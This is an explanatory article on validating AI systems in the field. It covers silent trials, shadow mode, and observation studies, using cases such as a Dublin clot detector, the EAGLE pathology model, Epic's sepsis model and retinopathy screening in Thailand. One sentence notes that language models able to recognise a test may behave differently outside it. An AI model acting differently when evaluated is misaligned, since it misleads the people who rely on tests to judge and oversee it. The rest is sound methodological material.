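# Field studies in the verification and validation of AI systems

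## What laboratory tests establish and what a field study is

Before they release an AI system, engineers usually test it on material they choose, such as a stored set of X-rays with known diagnoses, a simulated street, or a closed track. These are all laboratory tests, even when they take place outside a laboratory. A field study examines the system where it is used, or soon will be, on whatever cases arrive and with the people who have to act on its output. The two kinds of test reflect a distinction engineers draw for any product, between verification and validation.

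### Verification and validation

Verification checks that a system meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it serves its intended use in its intended setting. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, quotes definitions of both from the international quality standard ISO 9000:2015. Verification is confirmation, with objective evidence, that a product has fulfilled "specified requirements", and validation is the same confirmation for the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". NIST's *validation* entry also lists a systems engineering definition under which validation is a check against specified requirements, so readers need to look at what a team did as well as what it called the work.

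Tartal gives an example in *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)*, training slides on the medical-device rules that the US Food and Drug Administration has applied since February 2026. A firm wants a device to be portable, so it requires a weight of 3 pounds, give or take 1. For verification, the firm weighs the device on a calibrated scale, which reads 3.2 pounds, and confirms that it fits into a standard Coast Guard emergency bag. For validation, the firm places production units in bags that Coast Guard crews carry at several locations, and the crews report that they hardly notice the weight and want the device there. Weighing the device could not have shown whether crews would be willing to carry it.

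In machine learning, "validation" often means scoring a model on data held back from training, as *Systematic Literature Review of Validation Methods for AI Systems* (Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues, 2021) points out. This usage adds confusion because the score measures only one component, while a hospital or factory uses the whole system, including its data feeds, screens and staff.

The two checks can give very different results, as they did for a program that reads medical scans. In February 2023 the Mater Misericordiae University Hospital in Dublin connected a commercial program to its CT scanners to look for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung. The program read scans that doctors had ordered because they suspected a clot and scans they had ordered for other reasons, where a clot would be an incidental finding. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on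 routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* (O’Herlihy, Gorman and colleagues, 2026) compared the last four months of 2022 with the same months of 2023.

Such a program could meet a written requirement to flag nine in ten clots on a stored set of good scans, which a test team could verify in an afternoon, and still produce the results seen in Dublin. There, the program never analysed 1,179 of the 5,523 scans (21.3%) on which it should have looked for incidental clots. It flagged 21 of the 32 clots (65.6%) on the scans it did analyse, or 21 of 35 (60%) once the investigators added the three clots on unanalysed scans.

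Whether this is a failed validation depends on the program's intended use. Reported incidental clots rose from 0.35% to 0.63% of scans after the hospital introduced the program, so it may well have been useful as an extra check. But if it had replaced the radiologist's own search, it would have missed four in ten clots.

### What has to hold for a laboratory score to carry over

The most familiar condition is that the test inputs resemble the live ones. Developers of clot detectors commonly report results on curated sets, rich in scans whose contrast dye was timed to fill the lung arteries. Routine scans are messier, and in Dublin the program flagged 7 of 9 clots on scans from the late arterial phase, when the dye is still mostly in the arteries, but 9 of 16 on scans from the later venous phase. *Efficacy of an Automated Pulmonary Embolism (PE) Detection Algorithm*, which evaluated another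 hospital's scans, reports detection of 8 of 15 clots on scans ordered to look for them and 1 of 7 on other chest scans. Both samples are tiny, but they show a similar pattern. *Can Artificial Intelligence Really Help?* cites an exception, a retrospective study of over 3,000 cancer patients in which sensitivity, the share of true cases that a program flags, reached 97.3% on routine scans. A different product or a narrower group of patients may explain why this result differs from Dublin's.

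The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* reports a pooled sensitivity for heart attacks of 92.3% in retrospective studies, which use existing records, and 66.2% in prospective studies, which collect cases as they occur. The two groups contain different studies of different systems, so the 26-point gap does not measure how much any one system's sensitivity fell.

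Even when each live image looks like a test image, the mix can differ. The share of alerts that are correct, or positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common the condition is:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Specificity is the share of healthy cases that the program does not flag. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* reports a sensitivity of 74.5% and a specificity of 93.3% over 23,251 imaging studies in an emergency department. Only about 2.5% of those studies showed a fracture, and the program produced 431 correct alerts and 1,357 false ones, so its PPV, the share of alerts that were correct, was about 24%. On a test set in which half the images showed fractures, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a PPV of about 92%.

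A stored test set also cannot expose faults that keep files from reaching the program, because the tester hands it every file. The Dublin program analysed 96.8% of the scans that doctors had ordered for clots, but only 37.6% of coronary scans and 35.0% of scans of the aortic arch and neck arteries. Most of the loss came from a local fault in how the hospital's system selected and routed images, which the hospital corrected near the end of the study period after writing to the vendor. O'Herlihy and colleagues could not establish a cause for the remaining scan types. *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems* (2021) lists data loss among the problems that tests on historical data do not reveal.

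A program's effect also depends on the people who use it. An alert in Dublin went to a designated trainee radiologist, who opened the scan and judged the flag true, false or indeterminate. If the trainee judged the clot real, the patient was referred for review the same day. If the finding was indeterminate, the trainee arranged a dedicated scan of the lung arteries. The program can also affect people it never alerts. O’Herlihy and colleagues suggest that its arrival made radiologists search the lung arteries more carefully, and their study design cannot separate that effect from the program's own finds. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) write that arguably the biggest weakness of benchmarks, the standard test sets on which developers compare models, is that they leave out how people interpret output and what they do with it.

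A score must also reflect the outcome that matters. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a detector of collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.87. (AUC is the chance that the program ranks a random diseased case above a random healthy one; 0.5 is guessing.) The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain and 0.77 for those without one. A drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, and 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had one, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whose doctors had already found the problem. Field measurements can also fail to reflect the outcome that matters. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes a saving of reading time that was statistically significant but came to 1.5 seconds per chest X-ray.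 In Dublin, most of the detected clots led to an immediate change of treatment, but no clinical trial has settled whether patients with small incidental clots benefit from it.

Finally, the system in use has to behave like the system in the test. A new software version or a changed configuration can alter its behaviour. A model can also become less accurate through drift, a change over time in its inputs, users or setting. Language models that can recognise a test may behave differently outside it.

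*ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to validate AI tools locally, even when the tools carry the CE mark that European law requires. This means testing them with the hospital's own patients and imaging protocols, in the intended workflow.

### What counts as a field study

A field study is a planned investigation of a system in the setting where it does or will do its work. Zheng, Clark and colleagues (2025) describe the usual order in *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR*: investigators define a question, state a hypothesis, decide which data would bear on it, collect and clean the data, and then test the hypothesis. O’Herlihy and colleagues worked from existing hospital records, but they had a hypothesis (that more clots would be found), two set periods, and a rule for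 including consecutive adult patients. They also counted any unanalysed scan as a scan without an alert, which accounts for the whole difference between 65.6% and 60%.

A demonstration may take place in the same building as a field study, but it doesn't meet the same requirements. The presenter chooses the cases and when to stop, and nobody commits to counting the failures. If visitors watch a robot carry a plate across a full restaurant, they learn only that it can do so once.

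In-service monitoring is closer to a field study and harder to distinguish from one. It collects performance and safety data continuously after release, with no end date and often no single question to answer. Myllyaho and colleagues call such measures continuous validation, and found that few of the 90 papers they reviewed reported any. A study can use monitoring records as its data. California, for instance, requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report disengagements, in which the car leaves autonomous mode and hands control to the driver. Zheng and colleagues count an analysis of these reports as a field study. The reports by themselves are monitoring, but the analysis does seem to be a field study because it defines an event and relates it to the miles driven.

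Even a large collection of failures can't be used to calculate a failure rate without a measure of exposure, which is how much the systems were used. Zheng and colleagues make this point about the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held 878 reports. Nobody knows how many systems were in use or how many incidents went unreported.

### Where the test runs

Software engineers classify tests by where they run and which copy of the system they exercise. The standard scheme comes from Bertolino, Braione and colleagues (2021). *A Survey of Field-based Testing Techniques* reviewed some 80 studies. It defines a production environment as any environment in which an application can be fully operational, including the hardware, networks, sensors and settings, and the field as the set of all such environments. For a phone app, the field may be millions of handsets.

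Ex-vivo testing takes place in the development environment but uses information from the field. For example, the vendor of the clot detector could collect the Dublin scans that the detector missed and run them through it again in its own offices. Offline field testing takes place in the production environment on a separate copy of the system, such as a second installation on the hospital's servers that reads the same scans as the first. Many silent trials, in which staff do not see the output, take this form. Online field testing uses the same system that staff are using, so it represents real operation best but can also disrupt it most easily. A separate copy lowers this risk but does not remove it, because the copy may still write to a shared database or send a message unless engineers isolate it.

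Such trouble is worth accepting because some faults depend on field conditions that developers cannot foresee. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) calls these faults field-intrinsic. But the scheme concerns software faults, and Bertolino and colleagues left out usability studies and continuous experimentation, so it hardly applies to the trainee radiologist.

Researchers also use these terms in different ways. In *Quality Assurance for AI-based Systems*, "offline" testing means testing on historical data outside the application environment, which is nearly the opposite of Bertolino's use. In *Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems*, Caldas, Piñera García and colleagues (2024) follow Bertolino and count a simulation of a recorded fault as field-based testing, but not as field testing. In *Before Autonomy Takes Control*, Chur, Santos de Moura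 and colleagues (2026) use "field-based" for deploying a robot in its intended environment.

### From fixed test sets to routine use

The kinds of evidence in the table can also be arranged by realism. Each includes some part of real work, and the tester gives up some control to include it.

| Kind of evidence | What it brings in | What the tester gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Stored cases with agreed answers | Very little: the tester picks every case and can rerun it |
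| Simulation | A world that responds to the system's actions | Direct choice of each input, which now depends on the simulator's model |
| Staged tasks with recruited people | Human judgement and error | Exact repetition, because people learn and tire |
| Silent trial | Live inputs and the live data pipeline | Choice of cases, and answers known in advance |
| Supervised use | Staff who act on the output | A view of what would have happened without the system or the supervisor |
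| Routine use | Ordinary workload, habits and shortcuts | Close supervision, uniform use and often complete records |

This order is approximate. A silent trial uses real scans but involves no reaction from staff, so in that respect it is less realistic than a staged task. Simulations include motion, which still photographs lack, but the photographs come from real cameras. Simulators reproduce friction, bending materials and sensor noise imperfectly, and robotics researchers call the resulting difference in performance the simulation-reality gap. Using real hardware does not close the gap completely because, as Chur and colleagues note, a test on a physical robot may still take place in a laboratory.

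Field results are harder to explain than laboratory results because researchers have less control over the conditions. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* reports that the system performed differently from one centre to the next. It lists plausible reasons, including the mix of patients, portable X-ray units, detector types and local workflow, but the data could not show which of them was responsible.

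### What laboratory tests do better

In a laboratory, the tester can change one factor and hold the others constant. Zheng and colleagues describe an experiment on two classification algorithms in which the researchers varied the proportions of three classes in the data and ran every combination three times, for 252 observations. A hospital cannot control the proportions of different kinds of patients it receives.

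Dangerous conditions also belong in the laboratory. A simulated car can go through the same accident a thousand times, with different sensors or weather, without hurting anyone. Simulated tests also run automatically, so a team can repeat the full set after every software change and catch anything the new version breaks. Repeating the Dublin study after each update would take four months and several thousand patients each time.

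In a laboratory test, the system's output can also be checked against more reliable answers. A simulator holds the position of every pedestrian because the software put them there. In the Dublin study, the reference standard, meaning the best available judgement of the correct answer, was the original radiology report. The investigators looked at the images again when the program and the report disagreed, but their count leaves out any clot that both had missed, so the true sensitivity may be lower than 60%.

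Laboratory tests can find some failures that seem to need a field study. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found the chest-drain problem in a stored data set. A radiologist reviewed the detector's errors, noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain, and labelled the test images by whether a drain was present. Similar relabelling of hip fractures showed a sensitivity of 98.1% overall and 90.0% for subtle fractures. Better labels would not have revealed Dublin's routing fault, which arose only when the program interacted with the hospital's own systems. Robot developers commonly make a similar division, using simulation during development and real-world tests for validation. Zheng and colleagues add that physical tests are needed to check and calibrate the virtual ones.

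## Running a system silently alongside real work

The routing fault in Dublin was found only after the hospital had begun using the clot detector. A silent trial can expose such a fault earlier, while staff cannot yet see or act on the system's output. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as other names for the design. Vehicle engineers usually call it shadow mode.

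### The steps of a silent trial

Investigators first freeze the model, fixing its version and settings for the whole trial, because a change partway through would mix results from two systems. They then need software that finds eligible cases, runs the model and keeps records. Hospital teams have often written new software for each model. In *STEP*, Campanella, Croken and colleagues (2026) describe a reusable platform for pathology, the branch of medicine that examines tissue on slides. They have installed it at three institutions to test EAGLE, a lung-cancer program.

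When staff register a trial, they tell STEP which model and version to run, where to look for cases and how often. STEP then searches the laboratory's records at that interval, looking back over a set period each time. These periods can overlap, which helps to catch slides that enter the system late but means the same slide may turn up in several searches. To avoid counting a slide twice in the final accuracy figure, STEP builds a key from the slide's identifier and location and the model's name and version, and skips any slide whose key is already in its database.

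For each new slide, STEP sends a job to a local computer or to the hospital's computing cluster. The model returns a file with its score and the identifiers of the case, slide and run. If the model crashes or returns an invalid file, STEP can record a failed result in a standard form, and staff can retry the run under a separate key. The analysis needs to include these failures, because a team that dropped them would measure the model only on slides it could process, and would overrate it. The Dublin investigators would have made the same mistake if they had ignored the unanalysed scans.

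STEP stores the results in a database, away from the people treating the patient. It also has a dashboard, so the hospital has to control who can open it. The true outcome may arrive weeks later, and STEP can use the run's identifier to attach it to the stored result. The investigators then compare outputs with outcomes, following a plan they wrote before they saw either. The plan should specify the main measure, the score that counts as an alert, how soon a result must arrive to be useful, and how to handle failed runs. The investigators can use STEP's audit log to reconstruct which cases it found, which it submitted and which failed.

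Campanella and colleagues report that the platform works at three sites but give no accuracy or failure rates for those installations. Each hospital also has to build and check its own connection to its data. Kwong and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, advise that a clinic needs enough patients to finish the trial in a reasonable time, and a senior clinician who can secure the money and argue for the tool.

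### Missing inputs and late results

Stored records include information that staff learned about a patient after a live model would have had to make its prediction. Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026), in *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, warn that a model trained on health records can learn from the process of care as well as from the disease. If doctors order a certain blood test mainly when they already suspect an illness, the model can use the order as a clue. A developer can check the timestamps in old records, but these may be wrong or incomplete. In a silent trial, the model makes predictions as the data arrive, so a blood result that arrives on Thursday cannot affect a prediction made on Tuesday.

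The model's own result can also arrive too late. Suppose that a model catches 90% of the positive cases it processes, but that its results arrive in time for only 83% of all cases. If delay has nothing to do with disease, 83% of the positive cases also get a timely result, and the model catches 90% of those:

0.83 × 0.90 = 0.747

Staff could therefore have acted on about 75% of the positive cases. Among 1,000 cases with 100 positives, that is about 75 patients, compared with the 90 expected from the model's sensitivity alone.

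Delay often depends on disease, however. Very ill patients might have larger scans that take longer to process, so that only 60 of the 100 positives get a timely result. If 770 of the 900 negatives do, the overall share is still 83%, yet staff could have acted on only 54 positives. Investigators should report how many of the positive cases had a timely result, which they can work out only after attaching the outcomes. Both calculations assume that the model is equally sensitive in prompt and slow cases.

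### The EAGLE lung-cancer trial

EAGLE predicts from an ordinary stained slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Patients with the mutation benefit from drugs that target it. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, ran a silent trial of EAGLE at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The hospital gives patients with lung tumours a rapid genetic test, which takes about two days, and full sequencing, which takes about 18. Both use up tissue from a small biopsy. The trial tested whether EAGLE could spare some patients the rapid test.

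Each of the hospital's training slides was the last slice from its block of tissue, cut after the laboratory had removed material for sequencing. Live slides differ because someone has to decide whether to run the rapid test before that last slice exists. For the next stage, the team collected 765 more cases and used the first slice, which doctors use for diagnosis. Using the primary tumours in this second set, the team chose three pairs of thresholds, from cautious to permissive, and applied them unchanged to the silent trial. In each pair, a score below the lower threshold counts as negative, a score above the upper one counts as positive, and only the samples in between go to the rapid test.

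The trial ran from May to August 2024. Every hour, one program looked for newly scanned slides and another for lung-cancer cases on their way to genetic testing, and any match went to EAGLE. Of the 315 patients, 197 had samples from the primary tumour and 118 from metastases. In earlier tests, EAGLE's AUC was about 0.90 on primary samples but only about 0.75 on metastatic ones. The investigators therefore limited the main analysis to the 197 patients with primary samples, leaving out more than a third of the incoming patients because EAGLE did not look ready for use on their samples.

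On the 197 primary samples, EAGLE's AUC was 0.890, almost the same as its 0.896 on primary tumours in the second set. The thresholds mostly carried over too, but the cautious pair would have avoided fewer rapid tests than the team expected.

| Thresholds | Rapid tests avoided, second set | Rapid tests avoided, silent trial | Negative results that were correct, silent trial | Positive results that were correct, silent trial |
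|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 25% | 18% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Middle | 39% | 37% | 97.0% | 98.4% |
| Permissive | 43% | 43% | 96.3% | 98.4% |

The last two columns describe EAGLE and the rapid test working together. In 1,685 earlier patients, 95.4% of the rapid test's negative results and 98.8% of its positive results were correct. Campanella and colleagues conclude that the combination is no worse than the rapid test alone. The evidence is fairly weak, because the 95% confidence interval for the permissive pair's negative results runs from 93.0% to 99.2%, and a true value near the bottom of that range would mean more missed mutations than with the rapid test alone. The savings are also simulated, because the laboratory still ran the rapid test as usual. The trial therefore could not show whether doctors would have trusted EAGLE enough to skip it.

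EAGLE's result was ready a median of 44 minutes after the laboratory registered a sample for genetic testing, although the model needed only about 68 seconds per slide. That is much faster than the rapid test, which takes two days, but the more relevant limit may be when a technician scrapes the sample into the test cartridge, because EAGLE can save tissue only if its result arrives before then. The median also doesn't show how long the slowest cases took. The hospital could gain time by running the model earlier, since it usually scans the slides several days before the genetic tests begin.

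The trial checked EAGLE's results against sequencing, a strong reference standard, but could not score samples with too little tissue to sequence. Patients with such samples might gain most from a test that uses no tissue, and EAGLE tended to do worse on smaller samples.

Changing scanners could also make the thresholds unreliable. When the team scanned slides from another New York hospital on three makes of scanner, the AUC stayed between 0.87 and 0.88, but scores for the same slides on different scanners had correlations of only 0.83 to 0.94. A slide could therefore fall below a threshold on one scanner and above it on another, even with a stable AUC, because the AUC depends on how the model ranks slides rather than on the scores themselves. A hospital with new equipment may need to set its own thresholds before it starts using the model.

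The trial took place at the hospital that supplied EAGLE's training slides, so other hospitals may see worse results. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* reports an AUC of 0.83 for 1,759 patients at another cancer centre. About 60% of those slides came from primary tumours, so the fairer comparison is with EAGLE's AUC of 0.847 on a mixed set at the trial hospital.

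### The Epic sepsis model and alerts that staff could see

EAGLE's output could not affect whether a tumour had the mutation. Predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are harder to check because an alert can change what happens to the patient. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an outside check of that first version. They found an AUC of 0.63, below the accuracy in earlier reports, with a sensitivity of 33% and a PPV of 12%, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*. At those rates, for every 100 patients with sepsis, the model would miss 67 and flag 33, along with about 240 patients who did not have it. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*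 reports AUCs across studies from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. This version trains on each hospital's own data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the four systems, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version on the same visits. Epic's own tests at three sites had given 0.83 to 0.86.

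During this study, clinicians saw alerts triggered by the new version, while the old version, which had triggered them until then, kept calculating scores silently. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient may then count as a case that the model appears to have predicted. An alert can also prompt early treatment that prevents organ damage, which makes a correct alert look false. The investigators scored both versions against the same records, but only the new version's alerts could influence those records, so the comparison may favour the new version.

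Wong and colleagues acknowledge that the alerts may have inflated the model's accuracy. They found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch, and the hospitals changed nothing else about how they handled alerts, which makes a large distortion less likely. They write that it would have been ideal to run both versions silently at the same time. But the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, and a silent trial is easiest to arrange before anyone relies on the system.

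The study also had to account for inputs that arrive too late. Epic advises against using scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the investigators excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. These made up between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. At the University of Michigan, which had the highest share, a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining patients is equivalent to detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases. The lower figure slightly understates the model's usefulness, since a patient who already meets the criteria within an hour of arrival needs a prediction less.

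The investigators chose the 60% figure and set each site's alert threshold to reach it. The score required ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far more alerts than it planned for, or miss far more patients. At these thresholds, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. The investigators also used the stored scores to simulate, without disturbing anyone, a system that sends no further alerts for eight hours after each one. This cut the number of alerts substantially, but most of the remaining ones were still false.

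### What silent trials have measured

A scoping review by Tikhomirov and colleagues, published in *Nature Health* in 2026, found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. As far as Campanella and colleagues know, EAGLE's was the only one to test a model on routinely stained pathology slides. The trials share a basic design, but *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), an announcement from Adelaide University, which led the review, describes huge variations in how teams ran them and what they measured, and a lack of clear guidelines for either. The count therefore shows that the method has spread, but not that 75 systems have passed the same test.

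Some teams measure little besides accuracy. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London. The model predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions, and the team compared the stored predictions with the actual stays. This outcome is unusually easy to collect because hospitals record when every patient leaves. Kwong and colleagues had a harder outcome to measure in their study of blocked kidneys, where they counted a child as a positive case if surgeons operated. The decision to operate also depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes, so a correct prediction about the kidney could still be counted as an error.

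Few teams have checked whether silent results still hold once staff start using the system. *Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined groups that had introduced models to predict when hospital patients would get worse. Their silent evaluations lasted from two weeks to ten months, averaging 4.4 months. Only two groups used the same measures to report the model's performance before and after introduction. For the rest, readers can't tell how well the silent results predicted performance in use.

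Even a thorough silent trial does not show how a system affects the work. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent running can test accuracy, reliability, speed and compatibility with local data, but cannot directly establish that a system saves pathologists time. For a similar reason, *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) separates studies in which the system's outputs did not guide care from studies of live use.

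### Shadow mode in vehicles

In a car, shadow mode means a new driving program receives live camera and sensor data and calculates how it would steer and brake, but is not connected to the controls. A person or an older version of the software drives the car. The car compares the two sets of decisions and saves a recording when they differ by more than a set amount. Because the recordings come from ordinary drivers' trips, a manufacturer with many cars on the road can collect unusual situations much faster than a small test fleet could.

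When the driver and the program disagree, someone has to review the recording to find out which was wrong, since the driver may have braked late or missed a sign. If the car saves only disagreements, engineers will miss the cases in which both made the same mistake. A random sample of ordinary driving would help to find those.

The more serious limit is that the recorded journey follows the driver's decisions. Suppose a van begins to merge from a side road and the car's driver slows down to let it in, while the silent program would have kept the same speed. The recording shows the van merging safely, but it cannot show whether the van's driver would have waited, braked or hit the car if the program had been in control, because the van's driver was reacting to a car that slowed.

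Small errors disappear in the same way. If the program would have steered slightly too far to the left, the human driver keeps the car in the middle of the lane, and the program's next view is from the correct position. If the program had been in control, it would have had to recover from its own error, perhaps from a position it had rarely met in training. A program can therefore match good drivers' choices almost all the time and still drive badly.

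EAGLE's predictions don't change the pathology slide, so its accuracy when run silently should be a fair guide to its accuracy in use, at least while the patients and equipment stay similar. When a car merges, though, other drivers react to what it does, and the program driving it has to handle those reactions. Engineers can estimate them in a simulator, but to observe them they have to let the program drive, with a person ready to take over.

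## Observing people at work with the system

Once staff can see a system's output, they adjust to it. They may retake a photograph that it rejects, learn which alerts to ignore, or stop checking its answers. To detect these changes, researchers have to watch people work, ask them about it, and compare both with the system's records. Few studies of medical AI do this. Xu, Veillard and Kong (2026), in *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, charted 275 publications and found measures of workflow or process in only 13 of them (4.7%).

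An early and much-cited exception comes from Thailand, where Google installed a program that screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if it isn't caught early. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how nurses used the program. The model is old, but the study still shows clearly how this kind of research works.

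### Choosing sites and recording the old routine

An observational study can usually cover only a few sites, so researchers try to pick ones that differ in ways likely to affect the system, such as equipment, staffing and number of patients. If they choose only well-equipped sites with keen staff, they will miss most of the problems. MDedge's *Study of AI for Retina Disease Finds Many Unusable Images* describes a study at Temple University in Philadelphia, which found that retinal photographs from nine primary care practices were three times as likely to be unusable as those from two eye clinics. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how Google's researchers regularly visited 11 clinics in two Thai provinces, Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, over eight months.

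Researchers also need to observe the work before the system is introduced, so that they have a basis for comparison. In the Thai clinics, a nurse photographed the patient's retina, made a first assessment and sent the photograph to an eye specialist, usually somewhere else. Most nurses felt able to recognise the disease but not to judge how severe it was. They typically emailed normal-looking photographs in batches covering several weeks, and the specialist replied one or two weeks later. Some nurses sent suspicious photographs by instant message and usually got an answer in days, sometimes in hours. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, gives a wait of up to 10 weeks for the whole process, which may include the time before the nurse sent the batch.

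This baseline shows where a faster answer would help. Google's program could in principle give a result in under 10 minutes. That would save weeks for a patient whose photograph looked normal to the nurse. It would save less time for a patient whose nurse could already reach a specialist quickly.

### Watching, interviewing and checking the logs

During a visit, the researcher notes what happens and when, including who takes the photograph, how many times they retake it, and what they tell the patient while they wait. Interviews then help explain these actions. Questions about a particular patient that morning tend to work better than questions about what the nurse usually does, because people often describe the official procedure when asked about their habits.

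The system's logs cover the days when no researcher was there. They can show how many photographs a clinic uploaded, how many the program rejected and how long each result took. But they contain only events that reach the software. If a nurse gives up on a slow connection and sends patients home, the log may look the same as on a quiet day.

Researchers record the time and place of each observation so that they can match it to the corresponding log entries. One Thai nurse complained that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic could screen only 10 of them in the first two hours. Suppose the logs showed that each photograph took a minute to upload. With two photographs per patient, uploading would account for only 20 of the 120 minutes, and the researchers would need to look for another cause, perhaps repeated photographs. If each upload took five minutes, the connection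 could explain most of the delay. When an interview and a log conflict, either may be wrong, because a nurse may be recalling an unusually bad morning or a computer's clock may be off by an hour.

Observation can change the work. With a researcher in the room, a nurse may take more care over each photograph or avoid a shortcut she usually uses. Repeated visits help because people get used to the visitor. Researchers can also compare the logs from days with and without a visit. If nurses retake twice as many photographs on visit days, the retake rate in the field notes is probably too high for ordinary days. The Thai clinics also differed from ordinary practice because the patients had agreed to careful observation and medical supervision.

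### From field notes to findings

Months of visits produce hundreds of pages of notes and interview transcripts. Researchers analyze these by coding them, which means attaching short labels to passages so that they can compare similar events. Suppose a note reads: "Third attempt at left eye. Nurse says it looks fine to her. Patient asks if he can go." One researcher might code this as "retake after rejection", "nurse disagrees with program" and "patient wants to leave". A second researcher codes the same note independently. The two discuss any differences, tighten the codes' definitions and go back over the earlier notes. They can then group the codes into broader findings. A careful team also looks for cases that contradict those findings, such as a clinic where rejections caused no trouble.

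Coding lets researchers report that a problem occurred at, say, seven of 11 clinics. It does not give the share of patients affected, because the researchers chose when to visit and may have taken more notes on the mornings when things went wrong. They need a complete count from the logs to calculate that share.

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting small, early studies of AI that supports clinical decisions, carried out in live care before a large trial. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues (2022) set it out in *Reporting guideline for the early-stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems driven by artificial intelligence*. It asks investigators to describe how the system fitted into the work, who made the final decision and how users learned to operate it. They should also report how often people used the system, whether they used it as intended, why users went against any of its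 recommendations, and any changes the investigators made to it during the study. The guideline also asks for errors and malfunctions, harm to patients, and an assessment of usability that includes how users' performance changed with practice.

These details let a reader judge whether poor results came from the model, the training or the clinic. But DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline and does not set a required level of performance, so a study can follow it fully and still describe a system that is unfit for use.

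### Rejected photographs in Thailand

The program had done very well on stored photographs before it reached the clinics. *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Raumviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2018) reports tests on photographs of 7,517 patients from Thailand's national screening programme. For disease serious enough to need a referral, the program's sensitivity was 97.0%, compared with 74.0% for the 13 local graders. Its specificity was 95.7%, slightly below the graders' 98.2%.

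These figures exclude 4,595 of 29,943 photographs, about 15%, because either the program or the local grader rated them too poor in quality to assess for retinopathy. A laboratory test can leave such photographs out, but a nurse in a clinic still has to decide what to tell the patient.

*Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* reports that nurses in the clinics photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and that the program rejected more than a fifth of the images. Its developers had designed it to reject photographs below a certain quality to avoid unreliable judgements. At first, a patient whose photograph it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day.

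If the program rejected the photographs of 200 out of 1,000 patients, with one photograph each, this rule would send all 200 to a specialist. Among the other 800, a specificity of 95.7% would produce at most about 34 false alarms, roughly a sixth as many. Some of the 200 would have needed the visit anyway. The laboratory figures for sensitivity and specificity do not include referrals caused by rejected photographs.

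Nurses found the rejections frustrating, particularly when they believed that the eye was healthy and the appointment unnecessary. Some spent time retaking or editing the photograph. But an earlier study suggests that they could have been wrong about which photographs were good enough, and that lowering the quality threshold would have carried a risk. In that study, which involved local graders rather than these nurses, Raumviboonsuk and colleagues asked retinal specialists to settle a sample of disagreements between the graders and the program about whether a stored photograph could be judged for retinopathy. The specialists agreed with the program in 71.5% of cases and with the grader in 28.5%.

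The researchers changed the procedure instead. Beede explains that eye specialists began to review the rejected photographs alongside the patients' medical records, and the clinics stopped referring those patients automatically. This kept the quality check and spared some patients a journey and a day off work.

Slow connections caused a separate delay, because each photograph had to be uploaded to the remote computers that ran the program. In a silent trial, researchers could have counted the rejections and timed the uploads, but they could not have seen what nurses did about the rejections or how patients took the news.

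Nurses also saw advantages. They hoped to improve their own judgement by comparing it with the program's, and to use its results as evidence when doctors dismissed their assessments. "They don't believe us," one told Beede and colleagues. The program also allowed nurses to identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner. To find out whether nurses learned from the program, researchers would have to test them without it, before they started using it and again some months later.

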